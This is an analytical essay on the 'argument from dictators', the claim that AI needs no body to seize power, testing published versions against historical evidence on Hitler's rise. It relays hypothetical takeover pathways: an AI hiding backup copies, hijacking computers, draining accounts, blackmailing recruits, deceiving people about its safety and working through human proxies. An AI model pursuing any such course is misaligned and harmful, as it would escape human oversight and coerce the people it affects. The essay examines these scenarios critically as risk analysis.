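# "Dictators only ever gave orders": an argument about AI without a body, and its critics

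## The objection that software has no hands, and the answer from dictators

The argument from dictators is a reply to the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) cannot do great physical harm because it has no body. Writers on the risks of AI have used versions of it since at least 2016. It usually starts from the observation that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan conquered vast territories by speaking or writing, while other people marched, arrested and killed. If these rulers could do so much harm through words, then a machine that produces words should not need a body to be dangerous.

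The argument about dictators is a reply to the disembodiment objection, the claim that an AI cannot do great physical harm because it has no body and can only produce words, images and code. The objection matters to the larger dispute about AI takeover, the possibility that a system more capable than people, pursuing goals that nobody intended, could take control of the world from them. Someone who accepts the objection can grant that such a system would be brilliant, and even hostile, without worrying about it.

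Critics of the argument from dictators accept that rulers act through other people. But they say that the words of a ruler such as Stalin, who exercised power through appointments and signatures, mattered much more because of who sent them than because they were clever. Before these men gave orders to millions, they had bodies, reputations, posts and armed followers, and software starts with none of these. How much this difference matters depends on what the argument claims, and its published versions claim different things.

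### Words, power stations and repairs

*Memetic Judo #2*, a forum post on how to answer the objection, gives an example of how people state it. The speaker is not very concerned about strong AI so long as nobody puts it inside a robot, because its options in the physical world would be very limited. The speaker adds that the AI would probably not turn against humanity while it depends on humans to maintain its servers and power supply. The example combines two separate arguments, one about what the AI could physically do and one about its dependence on people, and both are stronger than this short version suggests.

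Text on a screen can have a physical effect only if a person acts on it, and that person can refuse, ask who the request comes from, or call the police. A large undertaking needs many such people. Anyone who wants to build a weapons factory needs land, permits, suppliers and workers, and sooner or later someone involved will wonder what the building is for. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a research organisation for the safety of AI in robots, make the same observation, though not to reassure anyone. They write that digital AI already automates knowledge work throughout the economy, but "it acts on the physical world only through human hands".

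*How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, is the fullest current discussion of AI's dependence on people. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagree about almost everything that follows from that dependence. They discuss what AI systems would need in order to keep going if every human died. The systems would have to run and repair the power plants that supply them. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon and etch the silicon into chips. Lee stresses how widely the remaining human jobs are scattered. Somebody has to be at a particular mine in Chile, climb a telephone pole, or get into a crawl space to connect the fibre. Some of the necessary knowledge has also never been written down. Lee suggests that if every employee of the semiconductor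 industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

Cotra answers that companies stand to make a lot of money by training AI on this kind of know-how, and that a sufficiently capable system could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. She thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee puts the chance within twenty years below 10%, with a median estimate of fifty years and some chance that it never happens. Even on Cotra's forecast, AI may still depend on people for years.

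An AI's dependence on people gives less protection than the sample speaker hopes, because every ruler has depended on other people too. Stalin relied on farmers for food. A ruler who needs farmers has a reason to keep them alive but no particular reason to leave them free, so dependence protects people against extermination much more than against domination. The dependence also may not last. One commenter under *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a recent forum post on AI and political power, suggests that an AI that persuades well but cannot yet run a civilisation could convince everyone that the technology is safe, speed up the deployment of robots that can do the remaining work, and then take over.

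Cotra and Lee also consider an intermediate stage, in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. Cotra asks whether a thousand or so unskilled workers might be enough to keep an AI population going. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, but agrees that such a society would be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do. He doesn't think people would tolerate it, and hopes they wouldn't. His doubt matters more to the argument from dictators than the technical question does, because anyone making that argument has to explain why people would obey the AI.

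Code runs machines, which weakens the usual objection that software produces only words, images and code. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, defines the kind of powerful AI that worries him as having no physical embodiment but being able to control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. A reader who finds that persuasive can answer the objection without appealing to dictators, and the answer gets stronger as more cars and factories run on software. The argument from dictators is more ambitious because it is supposed to work even if the AI can't control any machine with a motor and can act only through people.

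### The published answers, 2016 to 2026

The blogger Scott Alexander gives an early version of the argument in the *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). He argues that a single superintelligence, a mind much more intelligent than any human, would do better among humans than a single human would among lions, because it would have the whole of human civilisation to manipulate, socially or technologically. He grants that lions would tear apart a lone human who had nothing to make tools from, even though humanity dominates lions.

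Alexander's social example is Hitler, whom he describes as a gifted speaker who knew which hatreds his listeners harboured and used that skill and knowledge "to take over a continent". The technological example is Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous designer of Bitcoin, who posted the design to a cryptography forum, kept a store of the currency, and became a multibillionaire when other people adopted it. Both examples serve as lower bounds. If an ordinary human brain could do what Hitler did by persuasion, a superhuman persuader could do at least as much, and a superhuman programmer with internet access could likewise do at least as much as Nakamoto.

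Nakamoto is a much better answer to the disembodiment objection than Hitler, who appeared before his audiences in person. Nakamoto presumably had a body too, but early Bitcoin users dealt only with a name on a screen, which is about as close as a human gets to the situation of software. Alexander makes the feat sound a little too easy by reducing it to a single post. Nakamoto also wrote the first version of the software and spent about two years corresponding with other developers. If anything, this helps Alexander's argument, since it shows strangers cooperating at length with someone they never met. But Nakamoto ended up with a fortune and commanded nobody, so Alexander needs a separate story to explain coercion. In that story, a virus spreads copies of the AI to every computer in the world, including the ones that target nuclear weapons, and the AI then forces humanity to bargain.

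Toby Ord, then a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, answered the objection in Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from his book *The Precipice*. He calls the belief that an AI would need robots to seize control a major misconception, and blames Hollywood and the media for it. He grants that without robots a system can "only produce words, pictures, and sounds", but argues that these are exactly what taking control requires. He writes that the most damaging people in history were not the strongest, and that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan each gained absolute control of a vast territory by using words to convince millions of people to win "the requisite physical contests" for them.

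Ord concludes that an AI would not need robots so long as it can "entice or coerce" people to do its physical bidding. This requires more than the ability to convince people, which may take nothing but talk. Enticement takes money, or a promise from somebody who looks able to keep it, and coercion takes something to threaten with. Ord describes how an AI could get these. In his illustrative pathway, it hides thousands of backup copies on insecure computers, takes over millions more, empties the bank accounts it finds there, and then recruits people by blackmail, propaganda or payment. He points out that human criminals have already done each of these things over the internet. He estimates that this would make the AI about as powerful as a well-resourced criminal underworld, and that it would then escalate further, perhaps by manipulating the leaders of major powers. The pathway is coherent,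 but it looks much more like the growth of a crime syndicate than the career of any of the three men he names.

The argument can be made without dictators. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky asks how AIs can be dangerous without bodies, and answers without citing any historical ruler. He does not assume superhuman genius and relies instead on the number of AIs. On one set of cost estimates, whoever trains the first AI able to do the work of a person at a computer could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves. Karnofsky asks the reader to imagine the same number of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks people should worry about those humans, and should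 therefore worry about the AIs.

The comparison is a thought experiment and doesn't by itself prove anything about what the aliens could achieve. But unlike the dictators, its imaginary attackers start from the same position as software. Nobody on Earth has met them or owes them anything, so Karnofsky has to explain how they would get help. He says they would use deception, threats, and honest promises to treat their allies well once they are in charge. The allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names, so that an AI headquarters would officially belong to a human being.

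Geoffrey Hinton gave the argument its best-known image. Hinton, who shared a Turing Award in 2018 for work on neural networks, left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. On 3 May, Fortune (2023) reported, he told a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by video from his home that AI systems will have learned how to manipulate people from all the novels ever written and everything by Machiavelli. Even if they cannot pull levers themselves, he said, "they can certainly get us to pull levers". Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, reports that he then said a person who can manipulate people can invade a building in Washington without ever going there. Hinton also thought AI's dependence on people might be temporary. It might keep humans around for a while to run the power stations, he said, "but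 after that, maybe not".

Hinton repeated the Washington example on PBS the same month, alongside a comparison with a two-year-old who is asked whether it wants peas or cauliflower and doesn't realise it could have neither. He was more explicit about the building when he told CNBC, in a passage that *Thoughts on Hinton* quotes, "Trump didn't invade the Capitol, but he persuaded people to do it."

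The man who stayed away from the building was the sitting president of the United States, with tens of millions of supporters. An unknown voice on the internet has neither that office nor that following. The attack of 6 January 2021 also shows a limit. People entered a building because of what someone had said to them, which is all Hinton claimed, but they did not take control of the state. Congress reconvened the same evening and went on to certify his opponent's victory. Like the president, the parent in the other comparison has more than skill with words, because she controls the kitchen as well as framing the choice.

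The shortest version of the argument is a sentence that *Memetic Judo #2* credits to Karl von Wendt, a German novelist who also writes about AI risk. If an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, could not change the world significantly without a body, "neither could a human dictator", who cannot invade other countries on his own. Von Wendt starts with a dictator already in power and does not mention speeches, persuasion or how anybody became a dictator.

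Stuart Russell's version of the argument, from January 2026, starts earlier, with how dictators gained power. Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote the leading textbook on AI. DLD's *Stuart Russell* records his appearance at the DLD conference in Munich, in a session titled "How Not to Destroy the World With AI". According to The New World's *Germansplaining*, a column by Tanit Koch, Russell told the audience that the dictators of history had no giant laser eyeballs for frying whole armies. "They achieved power through speech," he said, adding that AI can already speak directly to billions of people.

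Russell is right to point out that software can reach billions of people, which is an advantage over Hitler and Stalin, who could never address so many. But the size of an audience doesn't show how many people would obey an order. Weather forecasts also reach billions of people, and that doesn't give forecasters the power to send an army into another country.

The same month, Amodei described the lack of a body as "the best possible counterargument" to the idea that a very capable population of AIs could take over the world. He replies mostly that such AIs could take control of self-driving cars and other existing robots, or build new ones. But he also doubts that control requires physical presence, since people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. A warehouse worker in Leipzig, for example, carries out decisions by an executive in Seattle whom she will never meet.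 She does so because she has a contract with a company that pays her, not because of how well the executive writes.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* is the most careful of the recent versions of the argument, though its slogan, "if he could do it so can an ASI!" (artificial superintelligence), sounds careless. The post grew out of a conversation with a friend who believes there is something like an efficient market for power. The friend argues that software can be compromised suddenly, whereas people notice a new trick, adapt and push back. The post responds with the examples of Hitler, Lenin and Bonaparte and, unlike most of its predecessors, separates two objections a sceptic might raise to them.

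A sceptic might say that dictators never fully ruled, since other people constrained them. The post replies that they could order their subjects to build whatever the military needed, and that this much power would be enough for an AI. A sceptic might also accept that dictators had power but say they gained it by luck, because they lived in times that happened to amplify them, and nobody can plan for that. The post answers that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his opening, and that an AI could wait as well. It could also back several ambitious humans at once, drop those who stall and put its effort into those who make progress. The post adds that Lenin and Hitler both wrote about their plans years before carrying them out, which is hard to explain by luck alone.

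That is a reasonable reply to a pure-luck theory, though few historians hold one. It is less effective against the view that dictators succeeded mostly because of circumstances and partly because of skill. There is also a severe selection problem, because the post concedes that most people with such ambitions fail, and the failures left fewer biographies. A portfolio helps with this only if the AI can run many attempts without any of them giving it away, which brings back the friend's point about a society that pushes back. One commenter also objects that persuasion often depends on more than words, because the same words have different effects when they come from a big, frightening man, from someone who looks like a small child, or from something the hearers take to be an AI.

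### Authority and office

The man in that comment gets his way through fear. Most people who give orders rely on something more mundane, as you can see in an ordinary school.

Suppose a head teacher emails the staff to say that the school will close at noon because of snow. The teachers send the children home, though none of them has checked the forecast and one or two think the decision is silly. Now suppose that a parent who is a meteorologist sends the same message, with much better evidence. Some of the teachers may agree with it completely, but none of them sends a child home. At most, somebody forwards the message to the head. The head has authority and the parent does not, where authority means a position from which people obey an order because of who gives it, whether or not its content persuades them.

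A head teacher's authority comes with her office, a recognised post that gives authority to whoever holds it. When she retires, her successor can close the school on his first morning, whether or not the staff like him yet. Her power is also granted, meaning it exists because other people or institutions respond to a particular person, signature or credential. If the governors suspend her and tell the staff, an email from her will no longer close the school, even though she writes as well as before.

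Other people can use a head teacher's authority. A deputy who writes that the head wants the school closed will empty the building, and so will a pupil who guesses her password and sends the order from her account. Both rely on borrowed authority, the obedience someone gets by acting through, or in the name of, a person who already holds an office.

The example partly supports both sides. Nobody needed to see the head in person at eleven o'clock, and an email sent from her account by a computer program would have emptied the school just as quickly, which weakens the disembodiment objection. But the email worked because governors had interviewed a human being some years earlier and given her the job, and nothing in the email itself could have replaced that appointment.

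### Three claims in one argument

The published answers differ in whether they concern using authority or gaining it through persuasion. Von Wendt's dictator already holds office, so he gives orders and other people carry them out. Ord and Russell discuss how someone gets into office. To apply to AI, the argument from dictators needs a third claim, that software could do these things too.

The exercise claim is that a ruler who already holds power acts on the world through orders that others carry out. The acquisition claim is that rulers gained that power mainly by using words. The transfer claim is that software that starts with no body, office or followers could also gain power by using words.

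| Version | What it points to | Claim about rulers | Step to software |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence FAQ*, on Hitler | Oratory that won a continent | Acquisition | More skill than Hitler, so at least as much harm |
| *Superintelligence FAQ*, on Nakamoto | A fortune made over the internet | None | Short, since nobody needed to see Nakamoto |
| Ord | Words that convinced millions to fight | Acquisition | Holds if an AI can entice or coerce people |
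| Hinton, in Brown | A building invaded from a distance | Closest to exercise | AI will manipulate people better than people do |
| Von Wendt, in *Memetic Judo #2* | A dictator who cannot invade alone | Exercise | If a body is needed, dictators are harmless too |
| Russell, in The New World | Power through speech | Acquisition | AI already speaks to billions |
| Amodei | People acting for others they have never met | Exercise, without the rulers | Physical presence may be unnecessary for control |
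| *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* | Hitler, Lenin and Bonaparte | Both | Human proxies take power on the AI's behalf |

The exercise claim is the safest of the three but proves the least. Von Wendt's sentence shows that the claim provides only a counterexample to the general principle that nothing can cause great physical harm except by its own bodily strength. Dictators cause such harm, and their own muscles contribute next to nothing to it. The principle is therefore false, and the disembodiment objection cannot rest on it.

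But refuting the principle that danger requires bodily strength doesn't show that an AI is dangerous, any more than it shows that the meteorologist can close the school. A sceptic can accept von Wendt's sentence in full and still object that an AI lacks authority, because nobody has to do as it says. The exercise claim doesn't answer this objection, because it assumes obedience.

Hinton's Washington example doesn't fit neatly under either claim. It looks like a case of using power already held, because the president was already in the country's highest office. Yet the people who entered the Capitol were under no one's command, and most of them could have stayed at home without suffering for it. If words moved them, as Hinton holds, the words came from someone who already had enormous standing. The case falls somewhere between obeying an order and being persuaded by a stranger, as a good deal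 of political influence probably does.

Ord, Russell and, on Hitler, Alexander need the acquisition claim, because they say their rulers *achieved* control or *took over* a continent. A listener who accepts that "they only gave orders" may not notice the shift from what these men did in power to how they got it. The two can differ greatly. A man might win office by speeches and rule by police, or win it through committee work and rule by speeches. Alexander's phrase about a continent combines the two. Oratory may have helped make Hitler chancellor of Germany, but the German army took Poland and France under orders.

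The transfer claim is the only one of the three about AI, and Alexander's talk of lower bounds makes it easier to see what it adds. Write H(s, p) for the harm that a persuader can do with skill s from starting position p. The starting position covers everything other than skill: a body, a nationality, money, comrades, the condition of the country. Hitler, with his skill and his position, did H(s_Hitler, p_Hitler). If more skill never hurts, then an AI with greater skill in the same position could do at least as much:

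H(s_AI, p_Hitler) ≥ H(s_Hitler, p_Hitler)

That lower bound is valid, but it doesn't apply to any real AI, because no AI will begin as a decorated war veteran in Munich in 1919. The quantity that matters is H(s_AI, p_AI), and we can't infer anything about it from the inequality without comparing the two starting positions.

Software in p_AI has both disadvantages and advantages compared with the dictators. It cannot stand on a platform, join a party under its own name or be anyone's old comrade. But if Amodei is right about the systems he expects, it can run as millions of copies working at ten to a hundred times human speed. Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of skilled workers and Russell's billions of listeners also belong in p_AI. Hitler, by contrast, could speak in only one hall at a time. The real disagreement between the two sides is over whether such advantages can replace a party,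 an office and an army. The historical examples cannot settle this by themselves, because every one of the rulers started from a human position.

The proxies in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* avoid part of the difficulty. If an AI works through an ambitious human, the human has the body and the nationality, stands for office and meets the generals. The AI needs only borrowed authority. This reduces the transfer claim from winning over a nation to winning over one person, or a few dozen in the portfolio version, which is much easier to believe. But the AI then depends on the proxy, who has authority of his own once in office, and it has to keep his loyalty without having any authority itself. The post addresses this only briefly, remarking that AI surveillance should make it easier for future dictators to monitor their subordinates. That would help the dictator, but it is less clear that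 it would help an AI advising him.

The exercise claim and the acquisition claim are both about the past, so they can be checked against the historical record. The published versions of the argument contain little such checking. Ord covers the careers of Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan in one sentence and uses the word "convince" for all three, but only Hitler made his name as an orator. Stalin was a party secretary, and Genghis Khan was a warlord of the Mongolian steppe.

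## Hitler: how much his speeches did, and what else he had

Hitler is the strongest example for the acquisition claim. If speeches did not bring him to power, the claim is unlikely to hold for Stalin or Genghis Khan.

People arguing about AI cited Hitler's career long before Alexander and Ord did, at least once to make nearly the opposite point. *On the Power of Intelligence and Rationality*, a 2009 post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, offers Hitler as evidence that intelligence is not what wins power for individuals. It disputes the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started the forum and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of AI. In his 2007 MIRI essay *The Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky points out that early humans had no claws, armour or venom, and that their descendants built nuclear weapons and walked on the Moon. He asks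 the reader to explain again why an AI could do nothing interesting over the internet until a programmer builds it a robot body. He adds that people who say success takes more than intelligence talk "as if charisma resided in the kidneys, rather than the brain".

The 2009 post accepts that intelligence made humans the dominant species, and that science did the same for Western Europe, but denies that either fact shows how one person can get ahead. It argues that Hitler and his party believed a great deal of nonsense and still took over a country of tens of millions "from nothing, in the span of fifteen years". They used skills such as yelling at huge crowds, which the post does not count as deliberate thought.

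Commenters replied that Hitler had put a good deal of thought into yelling at crowds. One wrote that he took classes in it and watched recordings of himself to improve. Some of the details are doubtful, but he certainly rehearsed. His photographer, Heinrich Hoffmann, took pictures of him practising gestures, and an opera singer, Paul Devrient, coached his voice in 1932. Another commenter thought the real skill was getting other people to work for you, by fooling them, paying them, or coercing them "if you have a gang or an army".

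Most of this quarrel is about whether oratory counts as intelligence. If charisma is in the brain, as Yudkowsky says, then Hitler's rise shows what a brain can do, and Alexander later used it as an example of this. The post assumes that Hitler started with nothing and talked his way up, and the people who replied about his rehearsals don't question that assumption.

### Munich, 1919 to 1923

In the summer of 1919 Hitler was thirty and had no career outside the army. Captain Karl Mayr, who ran an army propaganda unit in Munich, wanted men who could turn the troops against socialism, and sent him on a political course. One of the lecturers, the historian Karl Alexander von Müller, saw Hitler speaking to a group of other soldiers and told Mayr that he was a natural speaker. In August Hitler lectured to troops at a camp outside Augsburg. His speaking ability got him the job, but the army supplied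 his wages, his training and an audience of soldiers who had little choice about listening.

Mayr then sent him to observe the German Workers' Party, one of many tiny nationalist groups in the city. Hitler argued with a speaker from the floor, and the chairman pressed him to join. He did, but stayed on the army's payroll until the end of March 1920. Over the next year and a half, his influence came mostly from his speeches, which filled beer halls and brought in the admission money that kept the party going. When he resigned during a quarrel in July 1921, the other leaders gave him almost dictatorial powers to get him back, because nobody else drew such crowds.

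He became chairman of what was by then the National Socialist German Workers' Party (NSDAP, or Nazi Party) because he spoke so well, and no later step in his career fits the acquisition claim as closely. But the office gave him command of only a few thousand people, most of them in Bavaria, and even at this stage he had other help. The party bought its newspaper partly with money that a senior officer took from army funds. Its uniformed fighting force, the SA or storm troopers, threw hecklers out of his meetings so that he could finish speaking, and broke up his opponents' meetings.

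On the evening of 8 November 1923 Hitler tried to take power by force. The men who ran Bavaria were at a meeting in a Munich beer hall. The SA surrounded the building, and Hitler fired a pistol at the ceiling and forced three of the men into a side room: the regional army commander, the chief of the state police, and Gustav von Kahr, who headed the state's emergency government. Then he spoke to the crowd, which was angry with him. Von Müller, who was in the hall, later testified that he could not remember a crowd changing its attitude so completely in a few minutes. The three men came back to the platform and promised their support.

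Within hours, Kahr and the two commanders had left the building, taken back their promises and begun giving orders against Hitler. When he marched into the city the next day with some two thousand followers, the state police opened fire, and more than a dozen of his men died. His success with the crowd was of little use by morning. The three men could stop him without out-talking him because they still held the offices that Bavarian soldiers and policemen obeyed.

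### 455 appearances

Police arrested Hitler two days later, and a court sentenced him to five years, but he served only a small part of the sentence. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, describe how he used his detention to turn a battle group into a party that ran in elections. The Nazi fundraiser Kurt Lüdecke remembered him saying that although "out-voting them takes longer than out-shooting them", their own constitution would at least guarantee the result.

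After Hitler gave a rabble-rousing speech at the party's relaunch in February 1925, the Bavarian cabinet banned him from speaking in public for two years, and many other German states did the same. Attendance at party meetings fell. By March 1927 the party looked so harmless that Bavaria lifted its ban. Both sides can use this episode. The party declined while its best speaker was banned, but it also won less than 3% of the vote in May 1928, more than a year after Bavaria let him speak again. Prussia, by far the largest state, kept its ban until that November. The party's great rise came during the Depression.

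To find out what the speeches contributed, Selb and Munzert traced 455 public appearances by Hitler between March 1927 and March 1933, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. His staff chose large towns and, from April 1932, places near an airfield, so a simple comparison with the places he didn't visit would have been misleading. Selb and Munzert therefore estimated how likely each of about a thousand counties was to get a visit, using its size, its past vote, how close the contest for seats was and whether Joseph Goebbels, the party's second most important speaker, had been there. They then paired each county within ten kilometres of an appearance with a similar county further away, leaving out the immediate neighbours in case the speech had affected them too.

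For each pair, Selb and Munzert compared how much the Nazi vote had changed since the previous election. In September 1930, for example, it had risen by 12.7 percentage points in the counties without a visit and by 13.1 points in the counties with one, so the estimated effect of a visit is 0.4 points. The results below come from their appendix and are in percentage points of all eligible voters. The April 1932 row covers Hitler's own vote in the two rounds of the presidential election.

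| Election | Change without a visit | Change with a visit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | +12.7 | +13.1 | +0.4 |
| April 1932 (presidential runoff) | +4.0 | +5.2 | +1.2 |
| July 1932 | +19.3 | +17.0 | −2.3 |
| November 1932 | −4.9 | −4.7 | +0.2 |
| March 1933 | +11.1 | +11.6 | +0.5 |

Only the differences for April and July 1932 are clearly distinguishable from zero, and the July difference is negative, the opposite of what we would expect if the speeches won votes. Hitler tended to appear in cities, where the party was growing more slowly, and the matching may not have removed all of that difference, so the July result probably doesn't mean that he put people off. For 1930, the margins of error allow an effect of up to nearly three points, which is too small to explain a rise of thirteen.

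The one positive result came from an unusual presidential runoff. An emergency decree cut the campaign to six days, and the incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, did not campaign himself. Hitler hired an aeroplane and made 21 appearances, up to five in a day. He seems to have gained about one percentage point in the places he visited, but he lost the election by sixteen points.

Hitler's visits may also have changed elections without persuading anybody. Selb and Munzert found that in 1930 turnout grew by 2.4 percentage points less in the counties he had visited, and the Communists appear to have lost votes as a result. They connect this with the violence at Nazi campaign events. Some people may have stayed home because they were afraid of the men who came with Hitler.

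The study can't measure how much Hitler mattered to the Nazi vote as a whole. A comparison between counties misses anything that affected all of them equally, such as his fame. Selb and Munzert argue that news of a particular speech did not travel far, since most newspapers were hostile to him and the party's own national paper had few readers. That is reasonable for a single speech, but less so for a reputation built over ten years. Ballot papers listed the party as the "Hitler movement", and a farmer could vote for it because of him without ever having been within a hundred kilometres of him. The estimates also measure only what Hitler added to everything else the party did in a county, including speeches by many other people. And they begin in 1927, long after his speeches in beer halls had made him a party leader.

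### The followers whom vote shares miss

A fanatic and a lukewarm voter each count as one vote in an election. Lüdecke, the fundraiser, wrote that hearing Hitler in 1922 had been like a religious conversion, and he went on to seek money for the party abroad. If a speech to ten thousand people changed no votes but produced a handful of men like him, the figures above would not show it. Selb and Munzert make the same point, and say the speeches may have helped with fundraising, recruitment and the image of an energetic party.

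Recruitment is the easiest of these to check, because the party kept a card for every member. In *Bowling for Fascism*, Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017) compared a sample of the cards with the number of clubs in 229 German towns. They counted 22,127 clubs in surviving city directories from the 1920s, including choirs, gymnastics clubs, veterans' associations and rabbit breeders' clubs. Between 1925 and January 1933, people joined the Nazi Party at a 27% higher rate in towns with more clubs per head than the median than in the other towns. The connection holds after allowing for town size and the shares of Catholics and manual workers. It also holds for chess, hiking and other civic clubs alone, so nationalist veterans' associations cannot account for it.

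Hitler's speeches, on the other hand, had no significant association with joining the party. This test is weaker than it sounds, because it covers speeches from the early 1930s but members from 1925 onwards. Still, the result fits the rest of the evidence, in which new members were mostly won over by somebody they already knew. Emil Wissner, a salesman in Marburg who had belonged to gymnastics clubs since 1904, joined the party in 1929 and used his position in the clubs to bring in many others. Another member had thought of the party as a group of criminals until he learned that a colleague, "a calm, quiet person whom I esteemed very highly", was a local Nazi leader.

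People's response to the Nazi message depended heavily on who brought it. Wissner recruited by talking, so a defender of the acquisition claim could say that words still won the recruits. But a stranger handing out the same arguments on a leaflet would have lacked the local standing Wissner had from twenty-five years of gymnastics. Hitler needed tens of thousands of people like him, each with a place in a town that Hitler visited occasionally at most.

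Satyanath and colleagues found a strong link between clubs and joining the party in states with unstable governments. They found no link in the more stable states outside Prussia, and only a weak one in Prussia, which was also fairly stable. Their study compares towns, so it can't show why any one recruit joined, and its main estimate falls by about half when they compare only towns within the same state. Even the smaller estimate points to an organisation that spread from person to person, and its members also paid dues and campaigned between elections.

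By January 1933 the Nazi party had 850,000 members, and its paramilitary wing, the SA, was much larger than the army, which the Treaty of Versailles limited to 100,000 men. According to Satyanath and colleagues, the army held a war game in 1932 that showed the SA had a good chance of winning a civil war. In other, more cautious accounts, the army concluded that it could not handle Nazis and Communists at once while also guarding the Polish border. Either way, General Kurt von Schleicher, who became chancellor in December 1932, decided that he could not suppress the Nazis by force and looked for moderates in the party who might make a deal.

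### An appointment after a defeat

The Nazis won 37.3% of the vote in July 1932 and became the largest party in the Reichstag, the national parliament. Hitler demanded the chancellorship, and President Hindenburg refused. In November the party's share of the vote fell to 33.1%. Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933.

If votes alone had decided who held power, Hitler would have become chancellor in August. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) attribute his appointment to misguided manoeuvring between Hindenburg and a former chancellor, Franz von Papen, who thought they were constraining the Nazis. Under the constitution the president chose the chancellor, and Hindenburg was 85 and relied on a few advisers. He listened to Papen, who thought that a cabinet with only three Nazis, himself as vice-chancellor and conservatives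 in most of the other posts would keep Hitler in check. After weeks of private talks, Papen persuaded Hindenburg to appoint him.

This took plenty of persuasion, but it was nothing like shouting at crowds, and Papen was the one who persuaded Hindenburg. Hitler mostly just held out for the chancellorship. He was able to do that because he controlled a third of the seats in parliament and several hundred thousand men in uniform. Without that power, he would not have been in those talks at all, however charming he was.

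Ord's phrase about convincing millions is therefore partly right. Nearly 14 million people voted for the Nazi party in July 1932, and without them Papen would have had no reason to deal with Hitler. But they voted during a depression, when millions were out of work and the established parties were discredited, and voting for someone is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to fight for him. Hitler's support was also falling when he became chancellor.

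### What the office did for the speeches

Becoming chancellor almost immediately gave Hitler far more access to radio. German stations had broadcast hardly any politics before 1929. From then until January 1933 they carried more and more speeches and news in favour of the government, but the Nazis appeared only four times. In the five weeks between his appointment and the election of 5 March 1933, Hitler alone spoke on the radio 16 times. Goebbels wrote in his diary that the campaign would now be easy, since "we can call on all the resources of the State".

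Adena and colleagues used the position and power of radio transmitters to calculate signal strength in each district, then compared it with changes in the Nazi vote. While the broadcasts favoured the government, the Nazi vote grew more slowly where reception was better. The researchers estimate that without radio the party would have won 22.3% in September 1930 instead of 18.2%. The effect reversed once the Nazis controlled the stations. Without radio, the party would have won 41.0% in March 1933 instead of 43.9%, so five weeks of broadcasting account for about a quarter of its gain since November.

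The government's radio campaign in 1930 was more effective than the Nazis' in 1933. Assuming four voters for every radio subscription, the government's broadcasts changed the behaviour of an estimated 36.8% of the people whose behaviour they could have changed, and the Nazis' only 9.8%. It is easier to talk people out of voting for a party than into it. The Nazi campaign was also shorter and aimed largely at poor workers, many of whom had no radio.

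These effects are larger than those Selb and Munzert found for the speeches in person, and they count against the disembodiment objection because listeners in March 1933 heard only a voice on the radio, with no uniforms or torches in view, and some changed their vote. But Hitler was much the same speaker in February 1933 as in December 1932, when no station would broadcast him. In the earlier notation, *s* had hardly changed, while *p* now included every transmitter in the country.

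Radio seems to have brought in members as well. Before 1933, reception made no difference to how many people joined the party. Between February and May 1933, more joined where the signal was better, and the broadcasts account for an estimated 58% of the new members. It is hard to know how much of that was persuasion, because joining the party of government had suddenly become useful. So many people applied that the leadership, worried about opportunists, closed the party to new members that spring. Broadcasts could have led people to join by convincing them of the message, or only by convincing them that the Nazis were there to stay.

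The estimates all depend on comparing districts that differ in more than radio reception, because engineers put transmitters near big cities. Adena and colleagues allow for population and distance from the nearest city, and they find that reception had no effect on the vote in 1928, when the broadcasts were still apolitical. That makes it much less likely that some other difference between the districts explains the results. But they measure the effect of everything the stations broadcast, and they can't separate Hitler's speeches from the news bulletins around them.

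Even with the radio, the Nazis did not win a majority in the March election, and by then they were relying on more than speeches. A fire had gutted the Reichstag building on 27 February, and the next day Hindenburg signed an emergency decree that suspended most civil liberties. Police arrested Communist leaders, and the SA attacked Social Democratic meetings.

The Enabling Act of 23 March let the cabinet make laws without parliament. It needed a two-thirds majority, so Hitler needed the support of the Catholic Centre Party. He gave its leaders assurances about the churches and the courts, and they believed him or chose to. His words mattered here, but only because he was in a position to keep such promises. None of the 81 Communist deputies could attend, because they were in prison, in hiding or abroad. SA men lined the corridors. Otto Wels, the leader of the Social Democrats, gave a brave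 speech against the bill, and all 94 of his party's deputies who were present voted against it, but it passed easily.

*Gradual AI Disempowerment* (Eisenpress, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, cites Hitler as someone who first gained power through democratic processes and then removed the checks on it one at a time. This describes 1933 better than the claim that he won a continent with speeches. It also makes the example less useful against the disembodiment objection, because someone has to be eligible for an office before he can abuse it.

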